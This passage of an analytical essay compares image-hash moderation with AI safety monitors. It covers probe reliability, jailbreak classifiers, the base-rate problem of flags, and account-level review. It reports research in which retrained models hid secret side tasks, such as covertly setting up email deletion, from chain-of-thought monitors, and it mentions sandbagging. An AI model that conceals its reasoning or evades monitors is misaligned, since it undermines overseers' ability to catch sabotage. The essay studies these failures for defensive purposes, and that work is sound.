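- Flagging only what both detect catches 40% and wrongly flags one item in a million.

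Apple planned to use its second hash in the latter way. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) notes that such a hash can reduce the harm from forged matches but doesn't help with edited pictures.

Sandbagging is the main exception among the AI cases, because the model's actions reveal so little.

Probes can also seem to provide evidence that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues' probe appeared to detect harmful content inside Llama Guard in 17 of 19 encodings, according to a standard significance test. Only three of those results held up under stricter checks, which accounted for the length of the requests and for the probe having seen the same requests in plain text. In one cipher, the probe apparently found harmful content in 77 of 100 requests that the guard let through. But the language model underlying Llama Guard couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably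 responding to some surface feature. Before relying on a probe, a developer should test it on text that the model can't understand.

I would grade this prediction as mostly right.

### Stricter detection flags more innocent material

Loosening a single detector's threshold to catch more evasion almost inevitably flags more innocent material. Widening PhotoDNA's matching distance raised the number of false matches from one to 32. Jain and colleagues concluded that thresholds loose enough to hinder their evasion attack would probably flag more than a billion innocent pictures a day. On the AI side, the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon finding blocked more harmless coding requests.

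The prediction is less accurate when used to compare different detectors. Anthropic's later designs refused less real traffic than its first and, judging from the small counts available, also missed less.

A high rate of wrongful flags doesn't guarantee good detection, either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, harmful requests had extra marks on their letters and came with a sentence saying they were encoded. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100. It blocked 44 of 100 harmless requests that came with the same sentence but were in plain text. The harm gap is meant to expose this kind of blocking.

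### Where the analogy breaks

Unlike a hash list, a monitor that reads for meaning can recognise new content. In automated tests, the classifiers built by Sharma and colleagues stopped jailbreak attempts that used previously unseen strategies. But Facebook's classifier also judged content, and it missed the Christchurch broadcast because it lacked examples. Anthropic's invented examples ease that shortage, but they don't cover harms that nobody thought to write a rule about.

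Disguise also harms an AI model's output more than it usually harms an uploaded picture. The uploader starts with a finished picture and can see at a glance whether it is still recognisable after being altered. A model still has to work out its answer, and Claude lost much of its accuracy on science questions under two jailbreaks that disguised its output. This loss offers little protection on tasks that are easy for the model, because it can lose some accuracy and still complete them.

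A more basic difference is that a model can become harder to monitor even when nobody is trying to evade anything. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) started with 15,000 maths problems that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, had solved correctly. They had another model rewrite the reasoning in the voices of various characters, keeping the final answers, and trained gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten solutions. None of the examples involved hiding anything from a monitor.

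They then gave the model ordinary tasks with a secret side task attached, and scored the monitor with the formula OpenAI uses, which penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Model and instructions | Monitor's score | Side tasks caught, if it passed 95% of innocent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 | 99% |
| Retrained model, not told to hide | 0.68 | 72% |
| Retrained model, told to hide | 0.22 | 23% |

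The last column is converted using the 5% false-alarm rate that the researchers targeted when they set the monitor's threshold. The retrained model wrote less, but it also scored lower than the original when their reasoning was equally long. A larger model, Kimi-K2.6, behaved similarly after the same training. In one run, it set up the secret deletion of emails while its reasoning dealt only with the main task.

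Yong and colleagues wanted a model with unusual control over its reasoning, so their experiment shows that harmless-looking training can have this effect, but not how often it does. They used supervised training on examples, and reinforcement learning might give different results. But developers train models to adopt particular styles and characters, and they could easily extend that training to the reasoning without expecting any loss of oversight.

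Platforms also have accidental variants, such as pictures that a messaging service has compressed. But compression changes one file at a time, while training can change the reasoning in every later conversation. The developer has a chance to measure that change before release. In March 2026 OpenAI said it didn't know why its models controlled their reasoning so poorly, or whether that would last, and promised to report how well future models did. That reporting revealed the sharp rise in Astra.

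The damage in Yong and colleagues' model was also partly reversible. When they asked it to state what had influenced its answers, its score returned to about the original model's level on one set of questions and exceeded it on another. A platform, by contrast, can't expect much from asking uploaders to label their own evasions. Developers can't rely on the request with every model either, since Astra didn't become more revealing when OpenAI asked it to.

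Finally, a model can leave its reasoning unwritten, whereas an image has to exist before anyone can upload it. Yong and colleagues found that this matters most for easy tasks. The retrained model scored 0.16 below the original on physics side tasks it could do without written reasoning, and 0.07 below on those that required it. Side tasks that took many steps were also easier to catch.

That protection shrinks as models learn to do more without writing. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can handle this way has roughly doubled every year. In the British institute's maths test, the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was about three doublings.

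### A hypothetical million exchanges

Both kinds of detector look for something rare, which makes most of their alarms wrong even when the detector is good. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical example, that people have a million exchanges with a model in one day. Its monitor flags 0.05% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's final system refused real traffic, which gives 500 flags. Ten of the million exchanges are harmful, and the monitor catches nine. The share of flags that are correct is

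9 / 500 = 1.8%.

This monitor misses one harmful exchange in ten and wrongly flags about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Most of its flags are wrong because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. If 1,000 exchanges were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 1,390 flags, 65% of them correct. A developer therefore can't use a test in which half the examples are harmful to learn what share of the monitor's flags will be correct.

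Human review helps but is hard to do well. At five minutes each, one day's 500 flags would take a reviewer about 42 hours, or a working week. Nine of those flags, about one in 55, would be harmful exchanges. A reviewer who dismissed all 500 unread would be right 98% of the time and miss all nine.

Careful reviewers also make mistakes. If they uphold eight of the nine correct flags and about ten (2%) of the 491 wrong ones, more than half of the flags they uphold will be wrong. They would also have almost no chance of finding the tenth harmful exchange, which the monitor didn't flag, because a random check of 500 unflagged exchanges would include it about one time in 2,000.

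Sorting flags by severity makes reviewing them more manageable. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' programming tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct only 34 times, but it put about 7,400 tasks, or 13.6%, in the two mildest categories. The highest category is for actions that form part of a wider plan. According to OpenAI, it has been triggered only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. Any alarm for an event that hasn't yet happened will have a similar record, so this doesn't make the category useless.

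The harm done by a low share of correct flags depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag stops one answer, 491 people have to rephrase a question or go without an answer, but if it closes an account, the same errors are indefensible. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that people wrongly flagged for abuse images may lose access to their data and have their reputations damaged, even if the company later restores the account.

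### Judging accounts over time

Several flags on one account are much better evidence than a single flag. Suppose the hypothetical million exchanges come from 20,000 accounts with 50 exchanges each, and the wrong flags fall at random. About 485 accounts would then have at least one wrong flag, about six would have two or more, and probably none would have three. If one account sent all ten harmful exchanges, its nine flags would stand out. Apple applied the same reasoning in its rule of about 30 matches.

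The method fails if ten accounts send one harmful exchange each, because nine of them would have a single flag, just like hundreds of innocent accounts.

Wrong flags aren't spread randomly across users. Say 200 of the accounts belong to chemists, whose harmless questions set off the monitor 1% of the time. About 18 of the chemists would have two or more flags, compared with about four of the other 19,800 users. A rule that suspended anyone with two or more flags would mostly punish people for their profession. Reviewers can reduce this problem by reading an account's flagged exchanges together for signs of misuse, instead of only counting them.

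Keeping a record also makes trial and error riskier. Someone who needs thousands of attempts to get past a classifier will probably trigger it many times, although they can spread the attempts over several accounts. OpenAI combines safety signals from different conversations and has trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is gentler than a ban, but a wrongly flagged chemist might still lose answers she needs.

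For chain-of-thought monitors, the nearest equivalent of an account is the model itself. All of a model's runs share the same training, so one confirmed case of deliberate sabotage would be a reason to recheck the model's other work, including work no monitor had flagged.
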